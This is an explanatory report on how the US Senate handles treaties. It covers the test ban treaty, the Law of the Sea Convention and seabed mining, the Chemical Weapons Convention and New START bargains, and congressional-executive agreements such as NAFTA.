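After the vote, the treaty went back to the Committee on Foreign Relations, and a later Senate could still consent to it. President Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never pressed for a vote. In September 2016, the committee held its first hearing on the treaty since 1999 (Ambrose 2016, *Senate Holds First Hearing on Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Since 1999*).

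The United States last tested a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992 and has since kept to a moratorium. International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) reported that many Republicans who voted against the treaty said they still supported the moratorium. They could accept a pause that any president might end, but not a permanent commitment to other countries.

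The legal duty that worried Kyl comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work. The United States has not ratified that convention either, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The duty lasts until the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The Senate's vote probably did not end the duty, because the president speaks for the country abroad, and Clinton said within hours that the fight for the treaty was far from over. In September 2016, the United States and the four other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty stated jointly that a nuclear test would defeat the test ban's purpose.

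A president can end the duty without the Senate. The Bush administration did so in 2002 for the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, by writing to the UN secretary-general that the United States did not intend to join. No president has sent such a letter about the test ban. Donald Trump's first administration declined to seek ratification, and lawyers could read that as enough to end the duty. But it also pledged not to test unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it.

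In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and the United States had carried out none by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Early in 2026 the administration accused China of conducting a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that China and Russia deny testing.

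Data from the treaty's monitoring stations on the 2020 event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The stations already operate. On-site inspections might settle such a question, but they cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified, but nine of the 44 were not among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

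The United States can therefore keep the treaty out of force by itself, but ratifying it in 1999 would not have been enough to bring it into force. About ten years after the vote, NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, judged that the remaining states were unlikely to ratify before the United States did. That is plausible for China but less so for India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998. Russia ratified only months after the Senate's vote, even though the United States had not.

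Without the treaty's inspections, the United States has looked for substitutes. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise a decoupled nuclear test. By October the United States was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

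## The Law of the Sea Convention: never brought to a vote

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides rights over the oceans between coastal states and other countries. Each coastal state controls a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles and the fish, oil and minerals in an exclusive economic zone of up to 200, while other countries' ships and aircraft keep rights of passage. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, regulates mining on the seabed beyond national control. The convention has about 170 parties. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in October 1994, and the next two presidents also supported it, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

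### Reagan's objections and the 1994 agreement

The United States helped negotiate the convention between 1973 and 1982. Its navy wanted firm rights of passage, because more than 100 straits would become territorial waters as countries widened their territorial seas from 3 miles to 12. Ronald Reagan accepted most of the draft but objected to Part XI, on deep-seabed mining. When the conference adopted the text on 30 April 1982, by 130 votes to 4, the United States voted against it, and Reagan announced in July that he would not sign. In March 1983 he declared that the country would nevertheless follow the convention's rules on navigation, and he claimed a 200-mile economic zone.

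Other industrial countries disliked Part XI too. In July 1994, shortly before the convention came into force, governments agreed on a second text that changed Part XI.

| Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| Mining companies had to sell technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company | No such duty |
| The Authority limited production | No production limits |
| Members had to help fund the Enterprise | No duty to fund it; it must start with joint ventures |
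| The United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's council | A guaranteed seat |
| A review conference could change the mining rules over a member's objection | Amendments need consensus in the council |

George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, wrote in 2007 that these changes made the convention acceptable. Opponents cite Reagan's June 1982 diary, where he wrote that he would not sign even without the mining provisions. But in his public statements that year, Reagan offered American support if negotiators fixed Part XI, which supports Shultz's view. The agreement still kept the Authority, so it could not satisfy anyone who objected to any international body controlling the seabed.

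### From 19–0 in committee to 34 opponents

Jesse Helms, who also held back the test ban treaty, took no action on the convention while he chaired the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee approved it 19 to 0 in February 2004 under Richard Lugar, but Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader, did not schedule a vote. The committee approved it again in October 2007, 17 to 4, after President George W. Bush had urged the Senate to act, but Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, did not schedule a vote either. The convention went back to the committee at the end of each Congress.

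John Kerry of Massachusetts, the committee's next chairman, held new hearings in 2012. By then conservative groups were collecting pledges against the convention. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?*, 31 Republican senators signed a letter to Reid promising to vote no. Johnny Isakson of Georgia made the same promise to Kerry, and on 16 July Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire brought the total to 34, enough to block consent. Heritage Action (2012), which led the conservative lobbying, called the treaty "effectively dead". Kerry disagreed and still planned a vote late in the year, according to *DeMint* (Wong and Lengell 2012), but he never held one.

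### The case for joining and the case against

The Republicans who opposed the convention went against some of their party's usual allies. IPS's *U.S.: Republicans Sink Law of the Sea Ratification for Now* (2012) noted that both the navy and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the United States to join.

Naval leaders argued that the convention would give them a written right to send ships, submarines and aircraft through foreign straits. Opponents replied that the navy had managed for decades without it, The Washington Times (2012) reported. Most governments, including the American one, already accept the navigation rules as customary law, which binds states that never signed. Supporters answered that custom shifts as governments make new claims, while a written text is harder to change. Both arguments have some force, but membership does not guarantee compliance. China joined in 1996 and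 has rejected a 2016 tribunal ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

Businesses wanted secure title to the seabed. A country's continental shelf can extend more than 200 miles from its coast, and a commission of scientists set up under the convention reviews claims to the area beyond that limit. Boundaries that follow the commission's recommendations are final. Opponents of the convention thought the United States could declare its boundaries on its own, and in December 2023 it did, claiming about a million square kilometres. Russia has refused to recognise the claim. Oil companies may not mind such a dispute where no other country wants to drill, but mining companies in international waters have a harder problem, because the United States does not own the seabed there and cannot stop foreign rivals from using it.

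The statement that introduces the opposing senators' letter on Vote Smart warned that the country would have to hand over "billions of dollars in royalties" through the Authority, partly to hostile governments. The convention does require payments on oil and gas produced beyond 200 miles. A site pays nothing for its first five years and 1 per cent of the value of production in the sixth. The rate then rises by a point a year until it reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth year, where it stays. For a site producing $1 billion a year for 20 years, the bill would be:

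(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 9 × 7) per cent × $1 billion = $840 million, or 4.2 per cent of the $20 billion produced.

The payments could therefore reach billions of dollars, but only after a great deal of drilling in deep water far from shore. The United States would owe nothing on production within 200 miles, which includes nearly all American offshore oil. Supporters added that the council needs consensus to set the rules for distributing the money, so the guaranteed American seat would give the United States a veto over those rules. A veto would affect who receives the payments, but the United States would still owe them.

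The other main objection concerned sovereignty. Members must accept binding settlement of many disputes, and opponents expected foreign governments to bring environmental lawsuits. Supporters pointed out that members can exclude disputes about military activities. Members have no similar right to exclude pollution cases. In May 2024 the convention's tribunal advised that members must take measures to control greenhouse gas emissions because these emissions pollute the sea. The opinion is not binding, but it suggests opponents were right to expect climate cases.

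### Why leaders do not schedule a losing vote

Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty, but they cannot stop the Senate from debating it. In 2012 Majority Leader Harry Reid could have counted on at most 66 votes for the convention, which was more than the 60 needed for cloture but one short of the 67 needed for consent with all senators voting.

The Congressional Research Service explains that opponents can debate at length both the treaty and every proposed reservation, so reaching that defeat could have taken a week or more. A Senate leader who schedules such a debate loses those days for bills and nominations. Senators can shorten the process by unanimous consent, but determined opponents have no reason to agree.

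After a failed vote, supporters would also have had to explain a public rejection abroad. In 1999, 62 senators tried to prevent such a rejection of the test ban treaty. Waiting does supporters much less harm, because the Law of the Sea Convention does not expire and a later election might give them the votes they need. Opponents can wait too, since the United States stays out of the convention as long as there is no vote.

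A leader may still hold a vote when the count looks close, as Reid did that December with the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Obama had sent the convention to the Senate on 17 May 2012. Its drafters had drawn heavily on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and his administration said that joining would require no new legislation. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled in the Second World War, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it.

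The disabilities convention failed on 4 December by 61 votes to 38, when it needed 66, according to the Senate's record, *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. All 38 opponents were Republicans. Eight Republicans voted in favour, including Ayotte, who had helped to stop the Law of the Sea Convention five months earlier.

Home-schooling parents had campaigned hard against the disability convention, fearing that a United Nations committee would override their decisions about their children. Supporters replied that the committee could only make recommendations and that the resolution of ratification would keep American courts from applying the convention directly. Many opponents also objected to the timing. In September, 36 Republican senators had promised to oppose taking up any treaty in the session after the November election, so it is hard to tell how many votes the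 convention lost on its merits. Its similarity to American law did not help much, because opponents could ask why the country should join if nothing would change. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention again in July 2014, but no Senate leader has brought it to the floor since.

### The treaties now waiting

The Heritage Foundation's *Clearing Out the Bulging Treaty In-Box* counted more than 50 signed treaties before the Senate in October 1998, and over 30 more that presidents had not sent to it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's online list, *Treaties*, mixes pending treaties with approved ones and gives no comparable count for 2026. The list is also out of date in places. It gives January 2017 as the last action on tax agreements with Japan and Luxembourg, which the Senate approved in 2019.

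The oldest pending item is a labour convention protecting the right to form trade unions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association* records no action on it since 27 August 1949, the day it arrived. The table lists some of the later items that are also pending.

| Treaty | Subject | Sent to the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Labour Convention No. 87 | Trade unions | 1949 |
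| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Human rights | 1978 |
| Convention on discrimination against women | Human rights | 1980 |
| Law of the Sea Convention and 1994 agreement | Oceans | 1994 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Arms control | 1997 |
| Disability convention | Human rights | 2012 |
| Tax convention with Poland | Taxation | 2014 |
| Convention on unlawful acts against civil aviation | Crime | 2020 |
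| Agreement on biodiversity in the high seas | Environment | 2024 |
| Legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates | Crime | 2025 |

The biodiversity agreement was made under the Law of the Sea Convention, but it is open to countries that have not joined the convention. The Senate could therefore approve the agreement without acting on the convention itself.

Some of the waiting treaties have little organised opposition. A tax treaty with Chile reached the Senate in May 2012, the same month as the disability convention, but the Senate did not consent to it until 22 June 2023, by 95 votes to 2. The Senate usually approves tax treaties by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected for years because he thought the treaties let governments share too much of taxpayers' financial information. His objection meant that Senate leaders had to find floor time, and they were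 slow to do so for a modest tax treaty.

The Senate acted quickly on the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO after Russia invaded Ukraine. The 2022 edition of *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress* shows that the Senate received the protocols on 11 July and approved them on 3 August, by 95 to 1. In September 2022 senators also approved, by 69 to 27, an amendment limiting hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The American companies that make the replacements supported the amendment.

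As of August 2026, the Chilean treaty was the latest approval on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list. At its meeting on 1 December, the committee dealt with seven nominees and more than 200 diplomatic promotions but no treaties, according to its *Readout* (2026).

### Mining the seabed from outside the convention

American ships rely on the navigation rules as customary law, and the navy regularly sails through waters where it considers coastal states' claims excessive. For mining, the government relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), Congress passed that law in 1980 as a temporary measure until a treaty took over. Because the United States never joined the convention, the law still lets American companies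 apply to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to mine in international waters.

On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining inside and outside American waters. The two raise different legal questions, because the convention leaves each country free to mine its own seabed. Joining it would therefore not have prevented the auction on 19 November 2026 of two 20-year leases near American Samoa. *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa in first sale* (Wieffering, 2026) reported that the only bidder, a start-up called Wetstone U.S. Ventures, paid the minimum of $3 million for each lease. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) puts their combined area at 31.5 million acres, so the company paid about 19 cents an acre. The leases allow exploration, but mining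 would need further environmental approval. Three days before the sale, a court had ordered officials to look again at the risks to endangered species.

Mining in international waters conflicts directly with the convention. In July 2025 The Metals Company applied to NOAA for two exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that the Authority regulates. By September 2026 NOAA had certified an exploration application from the company, a step that comes before a licence, and conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the documents. The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision by mid-December on both exploration and commercial mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

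The Authority has not yet authorised any commercial mining, and in July 2026 its council again delayed rules for it, as reported in Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about the harm it may do, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

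The United States holds that countries outside the convention may mine the deep seabed as one of the freedoms of the high seas. Members of the convention have promised not to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules. An American permit would therefore protect The Metals Company against other American companies, but not against a foreign rival with a contract from the Authority. A member's government could also refuse to treat the company as the owner of the minerals it brought up.

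## The Chemical Weapons Convention and New START: consent won by bargaining

Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, both Democrats, each won the Senate's consent to an arms control treaty by negotiating with Republicans who doubted it. Under Clinton, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits making, storing and using chemical weapons. The vote on 24 April 1997 was 74 to 26, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997). Under Obama, the Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010.

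The Senate wrote some of the senators' demands into the resolution of ratification as conditions that bind the president, such as a duty to send a yearly report. Other proposed conditions would have stopped the president from ratifying until foreign governments changed the treaty or took some other step. Senators also asked for side payments, which are concessions outside the treaty, such as money for weapons.

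### The 28 agreed conditions

The Reagan and first Bush administrations negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States signed it on 13 January 1993, a week before Clinton took office. Clinton called off a Senate vote in September 1996 after Bob Dole, his Republican opponent in that year's election, came out against the convention. It was due to come into force on 29 April 1997, and the United States had to ratify it before then to be an original party.

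Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, introduced a resolution of ratification on 17 April, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997). It had 33 conditions. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 of them, and senators adopted those together on 23 April. Their text is almost as long as the convention itself, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. The main ones covered these subjects:

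- **Compliance.** The president must offer Congress at least four briefings a year, and must consult the Senate if another country's cheating threatens American security.
- **Money.** The United States would pay no more than $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, towards the regular budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections. It would withhold half its dues if the organisation did not set up an independent oversight office.
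- **Foreign aid.** Article X of the convention provides for helping members defend themselves against chemical weapons. The president had to certify that the United States would give countries such as Iran and Cuba nothing beyond medical antidotes and treatment.
- **Export controls.** Each member of the Australia Group, some 30 countries that coordinate their controls on dangerous chemicals, had to confirm that it would keep those controls.
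- **Tear gas.** The president had to certify that American troops could still use it in some peacekeeping operations, including against combatants.
- **The Senate's powers.** Any amendment to the convention must come back to the Senate for its consent.

Most of these conditions required nothing from other countries. The one on export controls did, but the Australia Group's members were friendly governments that could give the assurance quickly. Clinton sent Congress the required certifications the day after the vote, in his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he told senators that he would carry out all 28 conditions, though without giving up his constitutional powers.

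The condition on tear gas was a real concession. The convention forbids using riot control agents, such as tear gas, "as a method of warfare". Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, said in the Congressional Record that the administration had reversed a long-standing position. The Arms Control Association thought that the wording avoided a direct conflict with the convention but that other member countries might still question it.

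### The five conditions senators struck out

The other five conditions stayed in the resolution unless a majority of senators voted to remove them:

- Russia had to ratify first and comply with earlier agreements on destroying its chemical weapons.
- Hostile countries suspected of having chemical weapons, such as Libya, Syria, Iraq and North Korea, had to join first.
- The United States had to refuse inspectors from countries such as Iran.
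- The convention's members had to delete Article X and amend Article XI, which deals with trade in chemicals and related technology.
- The president had to certify that the United States could detect significant violations with a high degree of confidence.

Under the agreed procedure, senators could remove these conditions but not rewrite them. According to the Congressional Record, one of the convention's supporters told the Senate that four of the five required certifications the president could not make by 29 April, if ever. The other condition, on inspectors, would have let the United States ratify but might have led other governments to refuse American inspectors in return.

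The demand to rewrite Articles X and XI most clearly required renegotiation. A single member could block an amendment, so Iran could have kept the United States out by voting no. The conditions on Russia and the hostile countries did not require amending the treaty, but they also gave foreign governments the power to keep the United States out. RFE/RL (1997) reported that on 25 April, the day after the Senate's vote, Russia's lower house postponed its own decision, citing economic difficulties. Russia ratified that November. North Korea had still not joined 25 years later, so the condition on hostile countries would have kept the United States out all that time.

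Senators removed all five. Clinton also gave Trent Lott, the majority leader, a written promise to withdraw from the convention if other countries used Articles X and XI to spread chemical weapons. The promise addressed the same worry as the proposed rewriting of those articles, but keeping it depended only on the president. Lott voted for the convention, along with 28 other Republicans and all 45 Democrats.

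### What Helms obtained outside the treaty

Helms had long wanted to abolish three independent agencies and move their work into the State Department. They were the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States Information Agency, which ran cultural and information programmes abroad, and the Agency for International Development, which handled foreign aid. On 18 April 1997 Clinton announced that he would merge the first two into the State Department and put the aid agency under the secretary of state's authority. Congress passed the reorganisation in October 1998, and both mergers took effect in 1999.

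The timing of this plan suggests a trade, although the White House presented it as a reform of government. It came six days before the vote, and Helms let the convention leave his committee without a majority there having to overrule him. Clinton had secured a floor vote, but Helms still voted against the convention, and Clinton had to win the Republican votes he needed separately.

Two and a half years later, the same president lost the vote on the test ban treaty in a Senate with the same party balance. Bower (2008) compares the two votes and stresses how much the president led the effort to build a coalition of senators. Procedure probably also mattered. In 1997, the two sides negotiated conditions before setting a date for the vote, which they did not do in 1999.

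### Limits on inspections

The conditions that most changed how the convention works concerned inspections inside the United States. Inspectors make routine visits to sites that members have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge" inspection of any site at short notice.

One of the Senate's conditions bars inspectors from sending samples they collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Another requires a search warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. A magistrate can issue an administrative warrant for a routine visit, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant, which is harder to get. The 1998 statute implementing the convention also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

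The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, so some version of the warrant rules was probably unavoidable. The ban on exporting samples is harder to defend. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that detailed analysis at a certified laboratory may be the only way to establish whether a country has cheated. If Iran or Russia copied the American ban, inspectors would have to rely on laboratories inside the country they suspected. Besides, the chemical industry and the Pentagon had already accepted the convention's inspection rules.

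No member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules on criminal warrants went untested. The United States carried out its main obligation, to destroy its declared chemical weapons, but it finished in July 2023 and the original deadline was April 2007.

### New START and Kyl's price

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for inspections. An earlier treaty, START I, had expired on 5 December 2009. By the time of the Senate debate, the United States had been without inspectors in Russia for more than a year, as one supporter noted (Congressional Record, 2010). The Committee on Foreign Relations approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4 on 16 September (Woolf, 2011, *The New START Treaty*).

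Democrats and the independents who sat with them had 58 seats by December, so Obama needed nine Republicans if every senator voted. Republicans looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had organised opposition to the test ban treaty in 1999 and was now their deputy leader in the Senate. Administration officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010, according to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018).

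Kyl's main demand was money to modernise the weapons laboratories, factories and warheads. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for this work over ten years. In November he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support that month.

Obama kept the offer open and turned to Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. Tennessee's other senator, Lamar Alexander, had said of Kyl that "when he talks, we listen". Kyl voted against the treaty, but Alexander and Corker both voted for it. The money may also have mattered to them locally, because one of the largest projects in the plan was a uranium factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The administration also recruited Republicans from outside the Senate, including five former secretaries of state who endorsed the treaty in a joint newspaper article.

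Obama had a strong reason not to wait until January, when Republican gains in the November election would raise the number of Republican votes he needed from nine to 14. Thirteen Republicans voted yes and 26 voted no. The treaty received 71 votes, six more than the 65 required for consent with 97 senators voting.

### The dispute over missile defence

The treaty's preamble noted a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had issued a separate statement on missile defence the day before the signing. Many Republicans feared that Russia would use these words to limit American missile defences. The only restriction on missile defence in the binding text barred both countries from converting launchers for long-range missiles to hold defensive interceptors, or the reverse. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Missile Defense* (2010) quotes Robert Gates,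 the defence secretary, as saying that the treaty would not constrain American defences. The administration also asked for $9.9 billion for missile defence that year, nearly $700 million more than Congress had provided the year before.

John McCain of Arizona and other Republicans tried to delete the disputed words from the preamble. Russia would have had to agree to the new text, and senators voted the proposal down. The Senate instead put its position in the resolution of ratification, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Under one understanding, neither the preamble nor Russia's statement creates a legal obligation. A condition required the president to tell Russia that the United States would keep improving its defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and that this would give Russia no grounds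 to withdraw.

The Moscow Times (2010) reported that McCain voted against the treaty even though he had pushed for this condition. The condition helped more with other Republicans. Johnny Isakson of Georgia voted yes and, in the Congressional Record (2010), thanked the committee's leaders for amendments on the two contentious subjects, missile defence and modernisation.

Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican who voted no, complained that supporters had wrongly claimed any change to the treaty would kill it. He thought both countries should have been willing to negotiate changes to the text. But the speaker of Russia's lower house said on 23 December that Russia could ratify at once only if the Senate's conditions did not alter the core text. Russia's parliament approved the treaty in January 2011 with statements of its own. One named American missile defences, over which the two governments still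 disagreed, as a possible reason for withdrawal.

### Which promises Obama kept

Several of the resolution's 14 conditions required a report or certification, and Obama made the certifications before the treaty came into force on 5 February 2011. The larger promises had mixed results.

| Promise in the resolution | What happened |
|---|---|
| Provide at least the money in the ten-year plan | Obama requested the planned amount for 2012, but Congress provided less; his request for 2013 was below the plan |
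| Modernise or replace bombers, land-based missiles and submarines | Obama began the programmes and later presidents continued them |
| Speed up design of a plutonium laboratory in New Mexico and request full funding | The administration postponed it in 2012 and later cancelled it |
| Do the same for the uranium factory in Tennessee | Officials redesigned it; full construction began in 2018 |
| Seek talks with Russia on short-range nuclear weapons within a year | The United States sought talks, but they produced no agreement |
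| Continue all phases of a planned missile defence system in Europe | The administration cancelled the fourth phase in March 2013 |

These results partly reflect how senators wrote the conditions. The funding condition did not require anyone to spend the money. If Congress provided too little, the president had 60 days to explain how he would make up the shortfall and say whether the treaty was still in the national interest. Obama had to certify only what he "intends" to do about the laboratory and the factory. A senator who votes for a treaty in return for future spending depends on later budgets, and can no longer use that vote as leverage once the treaty is in force.

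### The treaty's expiry in 2026

New START was to last ten years, and its terms allowed one extension of up to five. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five years in 2021, without another Senate vote. American inspectors had worked in Russia until March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted inspections. The inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

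New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement had replaced it by June. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, reported that Donald Trump had raised "denuclearization" with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and described the response as very positive. The Chinese foreign minister's account of the meeting did not mention nuclear arms control. An American official said in April that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

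### Why presidents seen as doves pay more

Republican presidents won consent to similar treaties much more easily. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, George H. W. Bush's START I by 93 to 6 in 1992, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty by 95 to 0 in 2003.

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model. It has a president, a senator whose vote decides the outcome, and an expert senator who can endorse the treaty. Each politician's satisfaction with a given level of military spending is

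U = (1 − m) + g × m ÷ (m + f),

where m is the share of the country's resources that goes to its military, f is the rival country's share, and g is how much the politician values an advantage over the rival. The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing for. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

A politician's preferred level of spending is √(g × f) − f. If both countries spend 16 per cent, a politician with a g of 0.64 is content with that level, because √(0.64 × 0.16) − 0.16 = 0.16. A dove with a g of 0.36 would prefer 8 per cent, even if the rival kept spending 16 per cent. A president with that preference might sign a treaty while knowing that the rival will break it.

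The president and the expert know whether the rival will comply, but the deciding senator does not. A hawkish president's signature is evidence that the rival will, because a hawk would not cut weapons unless it was safe. A dove's signature is weaker evidence, so the senator looks to the expert. Defence experts tend to be hawks who want smaller cuts, and they can ask for something in return for their endorsement. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions the "ratification premium".

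In the model, an expert's endorsement can be credible even if the president won it with concessions. The expert would demand much more to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break, and the deciding senator can see how much the president conceded. A modest concession therefore suggests that the treaty is safe. This also explains why presidents bargain with experts instead of directly with the deciding senator, who does not know the facts. To convince that senator directly, a president would have to offer a concession so large that a president with a bad treaty would not match it.

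The evidence comes from two pairs of treaties, the later being the Moscow Treaty and New START. The Moscow Treaty limited deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and New START limited them to 1,550. But New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty required deeper cuts. Bush offered almost nothing for the Senate's consent to the Moscow Treaty, even though John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it flimsy because it had no inspections of its own. Obama committed about $85 billion to win consent to New START, although it was in some ways the more modest treaty.

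Richard Nixon easily won approval in 1972 for SALT I, the first agreements limiting long-range weapons. Jimmy Carter signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979 and needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Georgia Democrat. Carter had asked for the defence budget to grow by 3 per cent a year after inflation, but Nunn wanted 4 or 5. On 12 December, Carter agreed to about 4 per cent. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on the treaty.

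Kreps and colleagues treat SALT II as a near success, which seems generous. Five days after Carter's concession, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him that America was still falling behind militarily. The invasion of Afghanistan may have ended an effort that was already in trouble.

The New START comparison is stronger but has weaknesses too. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, the treaty contained new inspection rules for senators to examine, and Republicans had partisan reasons to deny Obama a success. In the model, a partisan opponent behaves exactly like a more hawkish one, so we cannot tell from the votes how much of the $85 billion Obama paid because he was a dove and how much because he was a Democrat. Some of the money was not a concession, since he agreed that the weapons complex needed some modernisation.

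Two treaties outside the case studies differed in how hard it was to win consent. The first President Bush's administration signed both the Chemical Weapons Convention and START II, a further treaty on long-range weapons, in January 1993, leaving Clinton to win the Senate's consent. The Senate approved START II by 87 votes to 4 in 1996, but the convention required the long bargain with Helms. A Democratic president did not always have to make large concessions, at least for a treaty that a Republican had signed.

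Hawkish presidents can win Senate approval more easily, but they may not reach an agreement to submit. In the model, a president who is hawkish enough will not offer the cuts that the other country requires. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) adds another reason. Hawks can credibly threaten to walk away, so they may expect better terms after an election and turn down a deal that would help both countries now.

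### Does bargaining weaken the agreement?

The bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention weakened it somewhat. The rules on samples and inspections made American compliance harder to check and gave other governments an example to follow. Rejection would probably have been worse for the convention, because the United States had one of the two largest stockpiles and would have kept it outside the inspection system. The five conditions that the Senate deleted would have done much more damage. Senators agreed to vote on them separately, which let Helms's supporters argue for them before a simple majority could remove them.

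The bargaining did not change New START's limits or inspections, but the side payments affected the wider purpose of arms control, because the United States agreed to deploy fewer weapons while spending more on replacing them. Kreps and colleagues point out that a dovish president who makes enough side payments can end up with a larger total military effort than a more moderate president would. Three senators raised a similar objection in 1979, when they urged Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT II by building weapons it did not cover.

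Russia does not seem to have objected to the extra American spending in either case, perhaps because it expected to modernise its own forces. Extra spending would be a greater problem if it paid for the capability a treaty was meant to restrain, since the other country could then decide its own cuts were no longer safe.

Obama's bargain paired limits on deployed warheads with programmes to build new submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The limits ended in February 2026, but the programmes did not depend on the treaty and continued.

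## SALT I and NAFTA: approval by majorities of both houses

Richard Nixon signed two arms agreements with the Soviet Union in May 1972, known together as SALT I. He sent one to the Senate as a treaty and asked both houses of Congress to approve the other by joint resolution. Bill Clinton also asked both houses to approve the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993. It took effect with 61 votes in the Senate, five fewer than a treaty would have needed. NAFTA and the SALT agreement that went to both houses were congressional-executive agreements, which Congress approves by ordinary statute.

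### From Texas to Bretton Woods

President John Tyler signed a treaty to annex the Republic of Texas in April 1844, and the Senate rejected it that June by 35 votes to 16. Tyler then asked Congress to annex Texas by joint resolution. The Senate agreed by 27 to 25 in February 1845, and Tyler signed the resolution. William McKinley also annexed Hawaii by joint resolution in 1898, when a treaty seemed unlikely to win two-thirds of the Senate. Texas is a weaker precedent than Hawaii because the Constitution separately lets Congress admit new states. That power does not explain the annexation of Hawaii, which did not become a state until 1959.

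Congress authorised agreements on tariffs more regularly. Under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, the president could cut American tariffs by up to half in return for concessions from other countries, without asking Congress again. Congress granted this power for three years and then kept renewing it. Presidents used it for dozens of agreements with single countries and, in 1947, for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the rules for most trade after the war.

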